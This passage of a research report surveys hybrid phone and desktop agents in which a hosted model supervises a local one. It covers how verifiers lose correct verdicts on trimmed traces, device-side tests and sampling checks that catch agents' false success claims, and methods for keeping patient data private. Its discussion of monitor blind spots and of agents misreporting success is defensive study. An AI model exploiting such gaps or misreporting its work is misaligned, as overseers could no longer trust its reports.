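One of the views tested closely resembles what a hosted model sees when it supervises a local agent. The verifier could see what a main agent had delegated to a helper and what the helper returned, but none of the helper's work. With this view, 30.9% of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record became wrong or disappeared. Merging several steps into one had almost the same effect (31.0%), and compacting the earlier history did less damage (20.3%). Restoring the missing evidence recovered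 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

The verifiers failed in different ways depending on their instructions. When they gave a verdict directly on merged steps, 15.8% of the previously correct verdicts became wrong and 0.7% were replaced by no verdict. When they first had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% were replaced by no verdict. The clinic should prefer a verifier that declines over one that is confidently wrong, because when a verifier declines, the device can send more evidence or pass the case to a member of staff.

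Uploading a trace with only the names of the actions and tools, and nothing the agent read or wrote, is a compromise that can reveal a missing step but can't show that the agent misread a sentence. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested this on lost verdicts with two of the models. Asking again with no new evidence recovered 23% to 33% of them. Adding the ordered names raised this to between 34% and 54%, while the exact record recovered 74% to 83%.

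Hiding more of the evidence did somewhat more harm. The two models lost 17% to 24% of their correct verdicts when a quarter of the evidence in the selected part of the trace was hidden, and 21% to 31% when three quarters was hidden. The researchers hid evidence to imitate how agent systems shorten their records, not to protect privacy, so they did not select it by sensitivity. A clinic that withheld only names and addresses might lose fewer correct verdicts than these figures suggest.

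### CORE and the right to ask for more

The device does not have to decide in advance how much the hosted model will need. In October 2025, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, presented a phone agent whose hosted model starts with a small part of the screen and asks for more until it can choose an action. Each step works as follows:

1. The device divides the screen into blocks of related elements, such as buttons and text fields, using the app's own layout. It chooses the coarsest division that gives at least three blocks.
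2. The local model suggests a next step for each block, with instructions not to reveal specific elements. The hosted model reads these suggestions, the user's request and the actions so far. It then chooses a suggestion or writes a better one.
3. The local model ranks the blocks by how useful they are likely to be for that step, and the device uploads the top one.
4. The hosted model chooses an element and an action, or reports that it can't decide. In that case the device adds the next block and the hosted model tries again with everything received so far.

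For example, when the task was to create a calendar event, the device uploaded the part of the screen about the new event but not the existing appointments.

Fan and colleagues compared this with GPT-4o reading every screen in full. The table gives the most successful pairing on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o with full screens | CORE | Local model alone | Screen elements uploaded by CORE |
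|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidTask, 143 tasks | 74.13% | 69.23%, with Gemma 2 9B | 32.87% | 55.6% fewer |
| AndroidLab, 98 tasks | 44.90% | 41.84%, with Qwen2.5 7B | 5.10% | 29.97% fewer |

The success rate fell by 4.9 points on DroidTask and 3.06 on AndroidLab. The drops were larger in two other tests. On 64 social media tasks, success fell from 70.31% to 60.94%, with 48.94% fewer elements uploaded. On AndroidWorld, another set of phone tasks, it fell from 35.34% to 27.59%, with 36.96% fewer elements uploaded, this time with Qwen2.5-Max as the hosted model.

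The researchers also had a separate language model label the sensitive elements. The number uploaded fell by 70.49% on DroidTask, from 969 to 286, and by 38.84% on AndroidLab, from 963 to 589. Both results come from the pairing with Gemma, whose success rate on AndroidLab fell by 7.14 points, more than the 3.06 points in the table. On AndroidLab, the number of uploaded sensitive elements about locations and schedules fell by 62%, but the number about finance and security fell only from 102 to 90. One of the apps is an expense tracker, where tasks are often about the private figures themselves, so the hosted model probably needed them.

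The option to ask for more blocks was essential. When Fan and colleagues limited GPT-4o to the top-ranked block, success on DroidTask dropped by 32.87 points to 36.36%, barely better than Gemma alone, and the saving in uploaded elements was no larger. Sending blocks in random order instead of by local ranking lowered success to 51.75% and cut the saving to 35.87%.

The headline reductions somewhat overstate the benefit because they count only the steps where CORE and the full-screen agent made the same decision on the same screen. Measured against every element on every screen, the DroidTask reduction was 46.24%. These figures also don't account for anything the local model's suggestions reveal about the blocks that stay on the phone. CORE took about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as GPT-4o alone.

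If a letter's summary gives a clear interval but omits a change to it on the second page, nothing in the summary would prompt the hosted model to request that page.

Later work on screenshots found a similar trade-off. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used phone-side software to mask whatever the task did not require. The leakage score fell from 0.766 to 0.268 in a 28-task test with planted private details, but the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld also fell, from 66.4% to 55.2%. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that masking private content lowers success, and that revealing only the private details a task needs recovers part of the loss.

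### MAI-UI and the steps nobody else checks

CORE reduces what the hosted model sees at every step. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) instead describes a phone agent from Alibaba that calls the hosted model only when the work goes wrong. A 2-billion-parameter local model operates the phone and checks every few steps for failed actions, repetition without progress, wrong inputs or other departures from the user's request. If it finds a problem and no sensitive data is present, it hands the task to a 32-billion-parameter hosted model, along with the history and a short summary of the error.

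On AndroidWorld, this raised the local model's success rate from 49.1% to about 65%. The hosted model alone reached 73.3%. The local model carried out 42.7% of the steps and finished 40.5% of the tasks without help. The error summary added 6.9 points, so the hosted model benefited from a description of what had gone wrong as well as the record itself.

The evidence for the privacy check is a single pilot case. The local agent kept tapping a login button without entering the password. The monitor detected this and proposed a handover, but the privacy check blocked the handover because the screen involved credentials. The local agent eventually corrected itself, but one case can't establish how often a blocked agent recovers.

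This rule gives the most sensitive steps the least oversight. The stronger hosted model can help with harmless screens, while the local model has to detect and correct its own mistakes with passwords, payments and medical records. At the clinic every letter is sensitive, so a strict block would stop every handover to the hosted model. Blocked cases would need to go to a member of staff or to a check that doesn't upload the record.

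### Tests that the device runs

The hosted model can write a test program from a description of the task, and the device can run it on the real letters and calendar. The tests for the clinic could include:

- every letter in the folder has a booking or a recorded reason for having none;
- the sentence that the agent cites appears word for word in the letter;
- the booked date matches the date of the letter plus the interval, within a few days;
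- no patient has two bookings from the same letter.

The first test finds a skipped letter without disclosing anyone's name. The date test is weaker, because a misread interval will pass if the test takes the interval from the local model. The program could instead search the letter for a number followed by "weeks" or "months" and flag any mismatch with the booking. That would catch "six months" booked as six weeks, but not a misunderstanding of "review once the scan is back".

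Programs can be better judges than models when they can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 desktop tasks. Programs that read the exact state of the application agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model that read the agent's trace and screenshots. The model could miss mistakes that were hard to see, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. However, the programs were finished and task-specific, so tests that a hosted model writes on the spot might do worse.

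A test also catches only the faults its writer anticipated. Mohammadi's rule checker had eight rules, which caught every fault of four types and no faults of the other two. A rule added later, which required the agent to use the tools in a set order, caught all 50 wrong-tool faults. It also flagged 27 of the 47 runs in which an agent working freely had passed the original rules.

If the clinic keeps labelled examples of past mistakes, the device can run a statistical check too. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in agents' closing messages. A person reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would have caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best language-model verifier. The classifier takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and adapting it to a new kind of work required 50 to 100 examples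 of each class.

Test results also disclose information. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 200 separate results can carry up to 200 bits, including which letters failed. Returning only the total number of failures reveals less but gives the hosted model little to work with, as with the recurring "not found" errors in the design by Radovič and colleagues. The clinic could send the total to the provider and keep the list of failed letters for its staff. If the provider might be dishonest, a person or a local filter would also have to review the tests themselves, because a test could be written to reveal whether letter 17 mentions cancer.

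### Checking a random sample

Some errors require a reader who understands the letter. The clinic could let the hosted model read a few letters in full, with the corresponding bookings, and choose them at random. If a share p of the records is faulty and the supervisor inspects n of them, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

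If 5% of the records are faulty, the supervisor needs at least 59 for a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one. For large batches, this number barely changes with batch size. A hospital with 20,000 letters could disclose 59 of them, or 0.3%, while the clinic would disclose nearly 30% of its 200. The formula slightly overstates what a small batch requires, because each correct letter the supervisor checks makes the next one more likely to be faulty. If exactly ten of the 200 are wrong, 51 letters are enough for the same 95% chance.

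A sample that reveals one fault can miss many others. A sample of 59 letters would contain about three of the clinic's ten wrong appointments, and the other seven patients would have to discover the mistake themselves unless the clinic rechecked the rest. Sampling is also poor at detecting rare errors. If only one letter is wrong, a sample of 59 has a 29.5% chance of including it, and the clinic would have to send 190 letters to raise that chance to 95%. A clean sample gives only limited reassurance, because if eight appointments in the batch were wrong, about 6% of samples of 59 would still contain none of them.

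The clinic must draw the sample from the letters, because a sample of bookings would miss any letter the agent skipped. Ordinary software should select the sample after the agent has finished, and the clinic should hold back the appointment notices until the check is complete.

The formula also holds only if the supervisor recognizes every fault it sees. If it rejects a share c of the wrong outputs (its catch rate), the chance becomes 1 − (1 − cp)^n. At a catch rate of 70%, the required sample grows from 59 to 85 letters. Every new batch also needs a new sample, so a clinic that sent 59 letters a week would disclose more than 3,000 in a year, including any private details that software on the device had not removed first.

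## Can private details be removed before a message leaves the device?

A clinic that sends the hosted model 59 letters a week could at least remove the names first. Software on the device can delete private details, replace them or make them vaguer before a letter is sent. But something has to decide which details are private and which the task needs, and in most of these systems that is largely the local model, the weaker of the two.

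### One message, cleaned four ways

Suppose the clinic's agent wants help with this message:

> Margaret Hollis, born 14 March 1961, of 12 Mill Lane, Ashford, starts apixaban for atrial fibrillation on 7 December. Dr Patel wants a blood test six weeks later. Which week should we book?

| Method | What the hosted model receives | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | ████, born ████, of ████, starts apixaban for atrial fibrillation on ████. ████ wants a blood test six weeks later. Which week should we book? | Nothing definite, because the start date is gone |
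| Typed placeholders | PERSON-1, born DATE-1, of ADDRESS-1, starts apixaban for atrial fibrillation on DATE-2. PERSON-2 wants a blood test six weeks later. Which week should we book? | "Six weeks after DATE-2", which the device completes |
| Rewriting | A patient starts a blood thinner in early December and needs a blood test six weeks later. Which week should the clinic book? | Mid to late January |
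| Abstraction | A patient in her sixties in Ashford starts a heart medicine in the week of 7 December. A blood test is due six weeks later. Which week should we book? | The week of 18 January |

Redaction deletes whatever a detector marks as private. Placeholders replace each detail with a label that shows its type, using the same label for the same person throughout, and the device keeps the list that turns the labels back into names. Rewriting uses a local model to compose a new message. Abstraction replaces each detail with a broader one, such as an address with a town. The age and town in the last row aren't needed to answer the question, so a careful system would drop them before making anything vaguer. The device could also move every date in a letter by the same secret number of weeks, which preserves the intervals, and then shift the dates in the answer back.

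*Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes placeholders that look like ordinary text. The name "Marie Curie" becomes "Ágnes Orosz" in one session and "Lucie Musil" in another, which makes the two sessions harder to link. "MARIE CURIE" gets the same substitute as "Marie Curie", but "Marie" alone becomes "Taru". A letter that switches from "Margaret Hollis" to "Margaret" might therefore seem to concern two patients.

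Redaction and placeholders both depend on a detector to find the private details. Microsoft's Presidio is a widely used toolkit for detecting them. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that labels private details in up to 128,000 tokens of text in a single pass. Developers can set it to catch more of them, but it then raises more false alarms.

### A student that asks a teacher

*Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* (Hartmann, Tran and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt from Google, paired a local "student" model with a remote "teacher". The student sends the teacher something related to its real problem, and the teacher returns worked examples. The student then uses these to solve the real problem itself.

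The researchers tried three kinds of request: a general description of the problem, a new problem of the same type, and the original problem with its names, places and numbers replaced. They also measured two kinds of leak. Entity leak is the share of names, numbers and other specifics from the original that survive in the request. For mapping leak, the teacher receives the complete original and has to pick out the request made from it among 100. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. These are the results on school math problems, with a 3.5-billion-parameter Gemini Nano as the student:

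| What the student sends | Score, as a share of the teacher's | Entity leak | Mapping leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3% | none | none |
| A description | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| New problems | 45.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| New problems, each set based on two originals | 45.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| The original with details replaced | 55.9% | 1.2% | 53.8% |

Replacing the private details gave the best score and removed almost all of them, but the teacher still matched more than half the requests to their originals because the structure and writing style remained. The test was a deliberate worst case, since a provider would rarely hold the originals. The clinic's provider could hold them if the hospital had used the same provider to draft its letters.

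The student's approach would suit a type of letter that the local model handles badly. The local model could invent a similar letter and learn from the hosted model's worked answer. The approach would not help check a finished booking, because the hosted model never receives the facts of the case.

In PAPILLON, a 2025 system by Li, Raghuram and colleagues, the local model rewrites the user's request to leave out private details and sends the new version to the hosted model. An automatic search tunes the rewriting instructions, but a small model still has to follow them correctly every time.

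### PrivScope and the leftovers in a payload

Hartmann's student and PAPILLON both start from a text the user wants help with. An agent's payload also includes details from the stored profile and earlier tasks, as in the dentist search. Seeam and colleagues describe an agent that learns when the user is free for a client meeting and later includes those times in a restaurant booking.

Their system, PrivScope, cleans each payload before it leaves the device:

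1. **Extraction.** The software looks for exact matches with the user's stored profile, then for fixed patterns such as email addresses, then for looser phrases such as symptoms. Names, contact details, account numbers and payment details go into a table that stays on the device.
2. **Necessity.** The local model receives the remaining details as one list and marks which ones the hosted model needs, with a confidence score for each. Rules then overrule it in one direction. A detail stays on the device if the verdict is garbled or unsure, or if the software can't trace where the detail came from. Anything from the profile or an earlier task also stays unless the current request depends on it, as in "the same dentist as last time".
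3. **Abstraction.** The software makes each remaining detail vaguer. Locations run from region through city and neighborhood to exact address, and a symptom might run from health concern through dental concern to tooth pain. Some details, such as the name of an insurer, have no useful broader form and go out unchanged.
4. **Local completion.** The hosted model returns a list of providers. The device ranks them using the exact address and the real calendar, and fills in the booking form from its private table.

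The third step needs a rule for how vague to be. If k₁ to kₙ are the levels of detail for the n items sent, with 0 the vaguest, the ideal is to

minimize k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ, provided that the hosted model's answer is still usable.

The only way to test that condition is to ask the hosted model, so searching this way during real work would require extra uploads. PrivScope therefore searches in advance on sample tasks. It starts with vague wording, makes it more specific where the answer fails, and stores the level of specificity that worked for each type of task and private detail.

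#### Results on 100 medical bookings

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 invented requests to find a medical provider. In one of them, the user wants a diagnostic visit for eczema and a possible sexually transmitted disease, works nights and depends on the bus after six. The local model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The comparisons were an unprotected payload, a rewrite by the same local model, and redaction with Presidio:

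| | Unprotected | Rewriting | Presidio | PrivScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that revealed a sensitive fact | 96% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| Average share of sensitive facts revealed | 81.2% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Re-identification score | 64.3% | 39.6% | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Task success, GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 86% | 73% | 82% |
| Task success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| Task success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 6% | 1% | 17% |

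For the re-identification score, a language model acting as the attacker guessed the private values from the cleaned payload alone, and a second model graded the guesses. The score therefore measures how much private information the attacker recovered, not whether it identified the patient by name. The attackers were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might recover more.

PrivScope's clearest gain was in protecting the stored profile, where it cut the share of sensitive facts reaching the hosted model from 17.7% without protection to zero. Catching these facts takes little judgment, because the software already has the values on file and only has to look for them. PrivScope did much less to protect what the user had typed. It still let through at least one sensitive fact in 88 of the 100 tasks, and nearly all of these facts must have come from the request itself, since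 only 0.3% of the stored facts that the request didn't mention got through.

Task success fell by five points with GPT-4o-mini and with Gemini, so on this measure PrivScope did no better than the simple rewrite. Claude Haiku usually gave general advice instead of naming providers, even with the full payload, so it is a poor test of the protection. Seeam and colleagues think Haiku's score rose because PrivScope removed exact addresses and earlier providers, which can trigger refusals.

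An answer also only had to contain something usable to count as a success. After PrivScope cleaned the payload, GPT-4o-mini named 54.1% of the providers it had named for the unprotected one, and Gemini named 69.6%. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between two answers. When Presidio redacted the payload instead, Gemini named only 7.5% of the same providers, because the tool often removes information a search needs, such as the location.

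The clinic's patient register is its equivalent of the stored profile. Software could search each letter for the patient's registered name, date of birth and address without using a model. It would still miss a misspelled surname or a mention of the daughter who came to the appointment.

### What a small model misses

A cleaning system has to judge which details in the text are private and which of those the question needs. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests these two judgments separately. With a job application, for example, the system would keep the candidate's education and mask the phone number.

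Even the first step, recognizing a person's name, is unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes a model that failed to recognize Italys as a person, although the text called her "she". In another case, a model mistook wording in the user's text for an instruction and included the name Albanir in its summary. Hospital letters contain a lot of such wording because they consist largely of requests.

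*P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much depends on the choice of local model. Its system gives the local model four sets of written instructions, for splitting a request into parts and flagging those with private details, deciding which parts it can answer itself, rewriting flagged parts before they go out, and assembling the final answer with the real details restored. A hosted model improves these instructions in advance, using summaries of what went wrong. A pattern matcher on the device checks anything about to leave for identifiers such as phone and card numbers.

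They ran it on 160 synthetic prompts, half of them medical or banking requests with labelled names and card digits, and on 600 real chat queries from PUPA, the benchmark released with PAPILLON. GPT-4o was the hosted model and also judged quality, measured as the share of answers at least as good as its own answer to the original request.

| Local model | Identifiers uploaded, synthetic prompts | Identifiers uploaded, real queries | Quality kept, real queries | Quality kept by the local model alone |
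|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.0% | 15.6% | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 10.0% | 27.3% | 68.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.3% | 28.3% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

On the synthetic prompts, the same system uploaded none of the identifiers with one small model and two thirds of them with another, Llama. Every patient name that Llama leaked was in a part of the prompt that the system sent unchanged. The pattern matcher recognized none of the names or card digits in this test, so the system relied entirely on the local model to catch them.

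A rewriter that keeps the useful details in a message tends to keep the private ones as well. PAPILLON was also erratic when Ryu and colleagues ran it on the real queries. With Llama, it uploaded 26.3% of the identifiers, but only 24.2% of its answers were as good as GPT-4o's. With Gemma, after they retuned its instructions for that model, 87.0% of its answers were as good as GPT-4o's, but it uploaded 78.8% of the identifiers.

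The last column of the table shows a problem for the whole approach. All three local models did better when they answered the original request alone, without uploading anything, than when they consulted GPT-4o through P2Skill. Ryu and colleagues had committed in advance to testing whether P2Skill would beat Gemma alone, and they report that it did worse. However, they hadn't selected the queries for difficulty, so the result doesn't cover the requests a local model can't handle, which are the ones for which a clinic would want a supervisor.

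They also tried a cruder rule that answers the whole request locally if any part looks private and otherwise sends it unchanged. On the real queries, this gave a better combination of privacy and quality than full P2Skill, with both Gemma and Llama. Rewriting private requests therefore seems worse than keeping them local, at least with models this small. *PAAC* had a similar problem on travel tasks, where placeholders hid the place names that the hosted planner needed.

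### Do PrivScope's gains depend on the local model?

Seeam and colleagues report that PrivScope's gains held across five local models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The re-identification score stayed between 19.4% and 23.8%, and no fact found only in storage reached the payload. When the same models just rewrote the payload instead, the score ranged from 43.4% to 65.2%, and two of them made the payload longer.

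PrivScope's steady results come from the parts that don't rely on the local model's judgment, namely the profile lookup and the rules that hold back leftovers. This is good evidence for taking some of the decisions away from the model. Other results varied more, with between 50% and 97% of tasks revealing at least one sensitive fact, depending on the local model. This was partly because some models wrote wordier payloads, which gave PrivScope more to clean.

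The test also stopped before any payload went to a hosted model, so it didn't measure task success, and a local model that withheld too much would have looked excellent. Both PrivScope and P2Skill used local models of at most 8 billion parameters. The larger models that a clinic could now run might judge better what to withhold.

Most of these percentages count details that somebody had listed in advance. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that counting the identifiers removed by tools like Presidio doesn't show whether a reader could still work out who the text is about. They score the tools by the risk that the person can be identified instead.

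### Perplexity's Hybrid Compute

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Perplexity released a commercial system of this type for Macs with Apple's own chips. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that a hosted frontier model breaks the task into parts, keeps the web research and heavy reasoning, and passes anything that touches private files to an agent on the Mac. The user picks one of three models to run that agent: Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a version of it that Perplexity has trained further and recommends, or Google's smaller Gemma E4B.

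Perplexity's Privacy Gate is a classifier on the Mac that scans outgoing material for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. When it finds something, the user decides whether that part of the task runs locally or goes to the hosted model anyway. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* contrasts this with an earlier Perplexity product that starts on the device and needs the user's permission to call the hosted model. A company administrator can set one sensitivity policy for everyone and inspect a record of what left each machine.

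The gate therefore decides only what is private, the first of the two judgments. The hosted model divides up the work, and a person or a policy settles the doubtful cases. This leaves the local model with less to do, but keeping private details on the device now depends entirely on the classifier.

Little is public about how well the classifier works. Perplexity has released a masking model that fits the description of the one in the gate. According to its model card, *pplx-pii-masking*, the model has about 600 million parameters and reads up to 4,096 tokens at a time. It labels people, account numbers, web addresses, dates, postal addresses, emails, phone numbers, secrets and "other" personal information, and scores how sensitive the conversation is as a whole. The card contains no error rates. At the press briefing Nuñez attended, Perplexity demonstrated, among other things, a lawyer's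 agent that worked on privileged files and, according to the company, sent out only anonymized legal questions. No independent measurement of what the gate misses seems to have been published.

Medical text could be a particular problem because none of the model's nine labels is for health information. Gear Live's *Perplexity’s New Mac Feature Tries to Keep Your Private Files* (2026) mentions a PDF of blood test results as something people would like help with. The model might catch a diagnosis as "other" or through the overall sensitivity score, but without published tests a clinic can't know how often it would.

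The clinic would also get many alerts, since every letter includes a name and a date of birth. If its policy kept all flagged material on the Mac, the hosted model could plan the work but couldn't check any of the bookings against the letters. If staff had to decide on each alert, they would have 200 decisions per batch and would probably soon start approving them without reading them.

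## What can the provider still infer when the private text stays on the device?

A message can pass a filter like Perplexity's and still reveal a lot to the provider. If a clinic asks how to fit 40 urgent heart scans into 25 free slots, the request names no patient, but it shows that the clinic has a backlog of heart patients. The provider can also learn from signals other than the text, such as the probabilities that two models exchange when they write together, and the timing and frequency of the device's requests.

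### The purpose behind a request

*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the purpose of a request into the context, which is the real-world setting, and the operation, which is the calculation or decision the user wants. In the paper's example, infections are rising and a health authority has to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The authority's local model replaces the hospital names, stock levels, demands and priorities with placeholders. The provider still sees a request to allocate limited supplies to hospitals so that shortages do the least harm, and might suspect an outbreak from that alone.

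One defence is to send the real request among plausible decoys, so the provider has to work out which one is real. Wang and colleagues' own method, PriCon, sends a different problem with a related mathematical structure, and the device keeps the key for converting the answer back.

To hide only the context, PriCon turns the hospitals into AI training jobs and the supplies into types of graphics processor (GPU). The hosted model explains how to allocate scarce GPUs among jobs with different priorities, and the device applies the same procedure to the hospitals. This request is still visibly about sharing something out, so hiding the operation takes another step. For one type of supply, the original problem is to

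minimize w₁ℓ₁(d₁ − x₁) + … + w_Hℓ_H(d_H − x_H), with x₁ + … + x_H ≤ B.

The H hospitals receive x₁ to x_H units, in whole numbers up to their demands d₁ to d_H. The weights w₁ to w_H are their priorities, ℓ₁ to ℓ_H measure the harm from a shortage, and B is the stock.

The device can turn the problem of dividing units among hospitals into a search for the shortest route through a network. Each layer stands for a hospital, and each point in a layer is a total of units handed out so far. A link to the next layer represents giving some units to the next hospital, and its length is the weighted harm from that hospital's remaining shortage. Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the stock is 10. If harm grows with the square of the shortage, the shortest route passes through totals of 6, 8 and 10, so the hospitals get 6, 2 and 2 units. PriCon presents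 this to the provider as a question about routing data through a communications network and leaves out the numbers.

Before the device sends anything, a local reviewer checks that no private values remain, that the purpose isn't recognizable, and that the device will be able to convert the answer back. If the answer doesn't work in practice, the device asks a follow-up question in the same disguise. This is one way to explain a failure without quoting private text, which the crash reports in the design by Radovič and colleagues risked doing.

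### Results on 100 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested three models in the local role, with DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the hosted model. DeepSeek also acted as the attacker and guessed the purpose from the complete conversation. The table shows how often its first guess was right, as a range across the three local models:

| What the device sends | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Both guessed | Rounds per task | Tokens per task |
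|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full task | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% | 1 | 0.5–0.7 million |
| The task without sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% | 1 | 0.3–0.4 million |
| The task with 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% | 8–9 | 2.5–2.9 million |
| The task with 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% | 36–40 | 11–13 million |
| A recast task, context hidden | 0% | 31–59% | 0% | 6–7 | 2.0 million |
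| A recast task, both hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 2.3–2.5 million |

Removing names and numbers did almost nothing to hide the purpose. Decoys helped considerably, but the attacker still guessed the operation far more often than the roughly 5% expected from picking one of 21 requests at random. With one local model, the attacker's success rate rose slightly, from 26% to 30%, when the number of decoys increased from 5 to 20. With full recasting, the attacker succeeded at most 2% of the time, even with five guesses.

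Hiding the operation also requires changing the context. When PriCon disguised only the operation and kept the original context, the attacker guessed the operation correctly on the first try in 2% to 3% of cases, because it could already infer an allocation problem from the hospitals and limited stocks.

The attacker saw only the text. A real provider also knows who its customer is, and a health authority that suddenly asks about data networks might look odd. The study doesn't test an attacker trained on pairs of original and recast tasks, which might learn to recognize common disguises. One of the three "local" models, GPT-4o-mini, is itself hosted, so the results don't show that a model on a clinic's own computer could recast problems this reliably.

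### What can be recast, and what it costs

Recasting suits tasks whose logic doesn't depend on their setting. The 100 tasks included budgets, financial models, logic puzzles and programming. Recasting doesn't suit factual questions, such as what a particular drug does, because the answer depends on the drug. Wang and colleagues suggest answering such questions from a local knowledge base. Complex tasks can also be hard to recast because the device may not find another problem whose solution converts back reliably.

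The study measured no loss of usefulness. PriCon solved 100% of the subtasks, although none of the three local models could complete the tasks alone. But every other method, including uploading everything, also scored 100%, so the test was too easy to reveal a small loss. The study also focused on tasks that can be recast. PriCon used roughly four to five times as many tokens as uploading the full task. The device can reuse earlier disguises for similar problems, which cut the number of rounds to about a fifth in some of the more demanding cases.

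Recasting also leaves much of the reasoning to the local model. In another example, PriCon turns a logic puzzle about five residents, their pets and their jobs into a cooking plan. The recast request describes a board of permitted cooking steps, with all invalid combinations already removed. The device must therefore encode the puzzle's rules in the board, and the hosted model explains how to find a path across it.

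The clinic could use this for scheduling by recasting the task of fitting 200 follow-ups into a limited calendar as a problem about delivery vans and time windows. It couldn't do this when asking whether "review once the scan is back" justifies a particular booking, because the hosted model would need to read that sentence.

### When two models write one text together

In some systems, the local and hosted models write a text together, one token at a time. This is called collaborative decoding. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In collaborative decoding, the local model has read the private text, and the hosted model has only the public question and the words written so far. The system combines their probabilities:

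p_fused = α · p_hosted + (1 − α) · p_local,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the hosted model. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, set α to 0.3. Suppose the text so far is "The patient should return in six". The hosted model gives "weeks" 60% and "months" 40%. The local model has read the letter and gives "months" 95% and "weeks" 5%. The fused probability of "months" is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 78.5%, so the system writes "months".

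If the fusion happens on the provider's servers, the device uploads the local model's probabilities at every step. The provider can see that the local model gives "months" a probability close to 1, and which other words were candidates. If the fusion happens on the device, the provider sends the hosted model's probabilities and the device picks the token. The device must then send that token back, because the hosted model needs it to continue. Either way, the provider ends up with the whole generated text.

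Zhang and colleagues measured the leak on 1,000 medical and 1,000 commonsense questions. Each question came with a private passage in which they had marked the words needed for the answer, called private evidence. The hosted model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and the local one had 1.5 billion parameters. They collected the 100 most likely tokens at each step from the probabilities available to the provider, then checked how much of the private evidence appeared among all the collected tokens. In a run on 200 examples, about 60% of it appeared with fusion on the servers and 50% with fusion on the device. On the full medical set, the figures were 56.6% and 43.0%.

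When prompted to reconstruct the private passage from these tokens, the hosted model recovered 41.1% of the passage's words with server fusion and 39.2% with device fusion. These figures count single words, so the provider would get many of the terms in a letter but not necessarily who had which symptom. The attack used a simple prompt, and a model trained for the purpose might recover more.

Some of the measured exposure would have occurred without any leak, because a model given a medical question will have medical words among its candidates anyway. In one device-side test, the researchers so heavily penalized words favored by the private text that accuracy fell to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The measure still counted 25.6% of the evidence as exposed.

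#### A defence that works mainly for server fusion

The researchers' defence, CoVeil, weighs how much each uploaded probability helps against how much it might reveal. It treats a large difference between the two models as a sign that the private text influenced the local model. With fusion on the servers, CoVeil cut the exposed evidence by 75.7% on the medical questions and 87.2% on the commonsense ones, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

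Most of this reduction comes from sending less. With the privacy weight at zero, CoVeil's formula has the device upload at most one probability per step, that of the token the two models would jointly choose. At that setting, exposure on the medical questions was already down to 13.7%. Raising the weight to its maximum reduced exposure to 5.8%, but accuracy fell from 59.4% to 51.9%.

The 87.2% figure also counts only the probabilities that the device uploads. A provider that does the fusion also has the finished text, which it could analyze just as it would with device fusion. In that setting, CoVeil reduced exposure on the medical questions only from 43.0% to 40.4%, and accuracy fell by three points.

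Joint writing raised accuracy on the medical questions to 59.6%, compared with 44.5% for the better of the two models alone. But it suits only tasks whose output the provider is allowed to read, such as choosing one of four listed options. If the clinic used it to summarize a patient's letter, the provider would receive the entire summary.

*Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that turns the user's text into lists of numbers before sending it. The provider must decrypt these numbers to run its part of the model, and it also receives the chosen tokens. Keeping some of the model's components on the device makes the text harder to recover, but Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

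### How harmless messages add up

Most of the exposure from joint writing builds up over many steps, since a single step reveals little. Exposure also builds up across separate messages. Suppose the clinic's agent asks three questions about one patient: which appointment slots suit someone who works nights, how to prepare someone on a blood thinner for a procedure, and which rooms have step-free access. If each detail fits one in six of the 200 patients and the details are unrelated, about 33 patients fit the first question, about six fit the first two, and only one is likely to fit all three.

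The provider can combine the answers only if it can tell that they concern the same patient. A shared session, a placeholder that keeps the same meaning across messages, or three messages sent within a minute would show this. This is why PlanTwin keeps a running disclosure budget for each file, and why Wang and colleagues judge privacy over the whole conversation.

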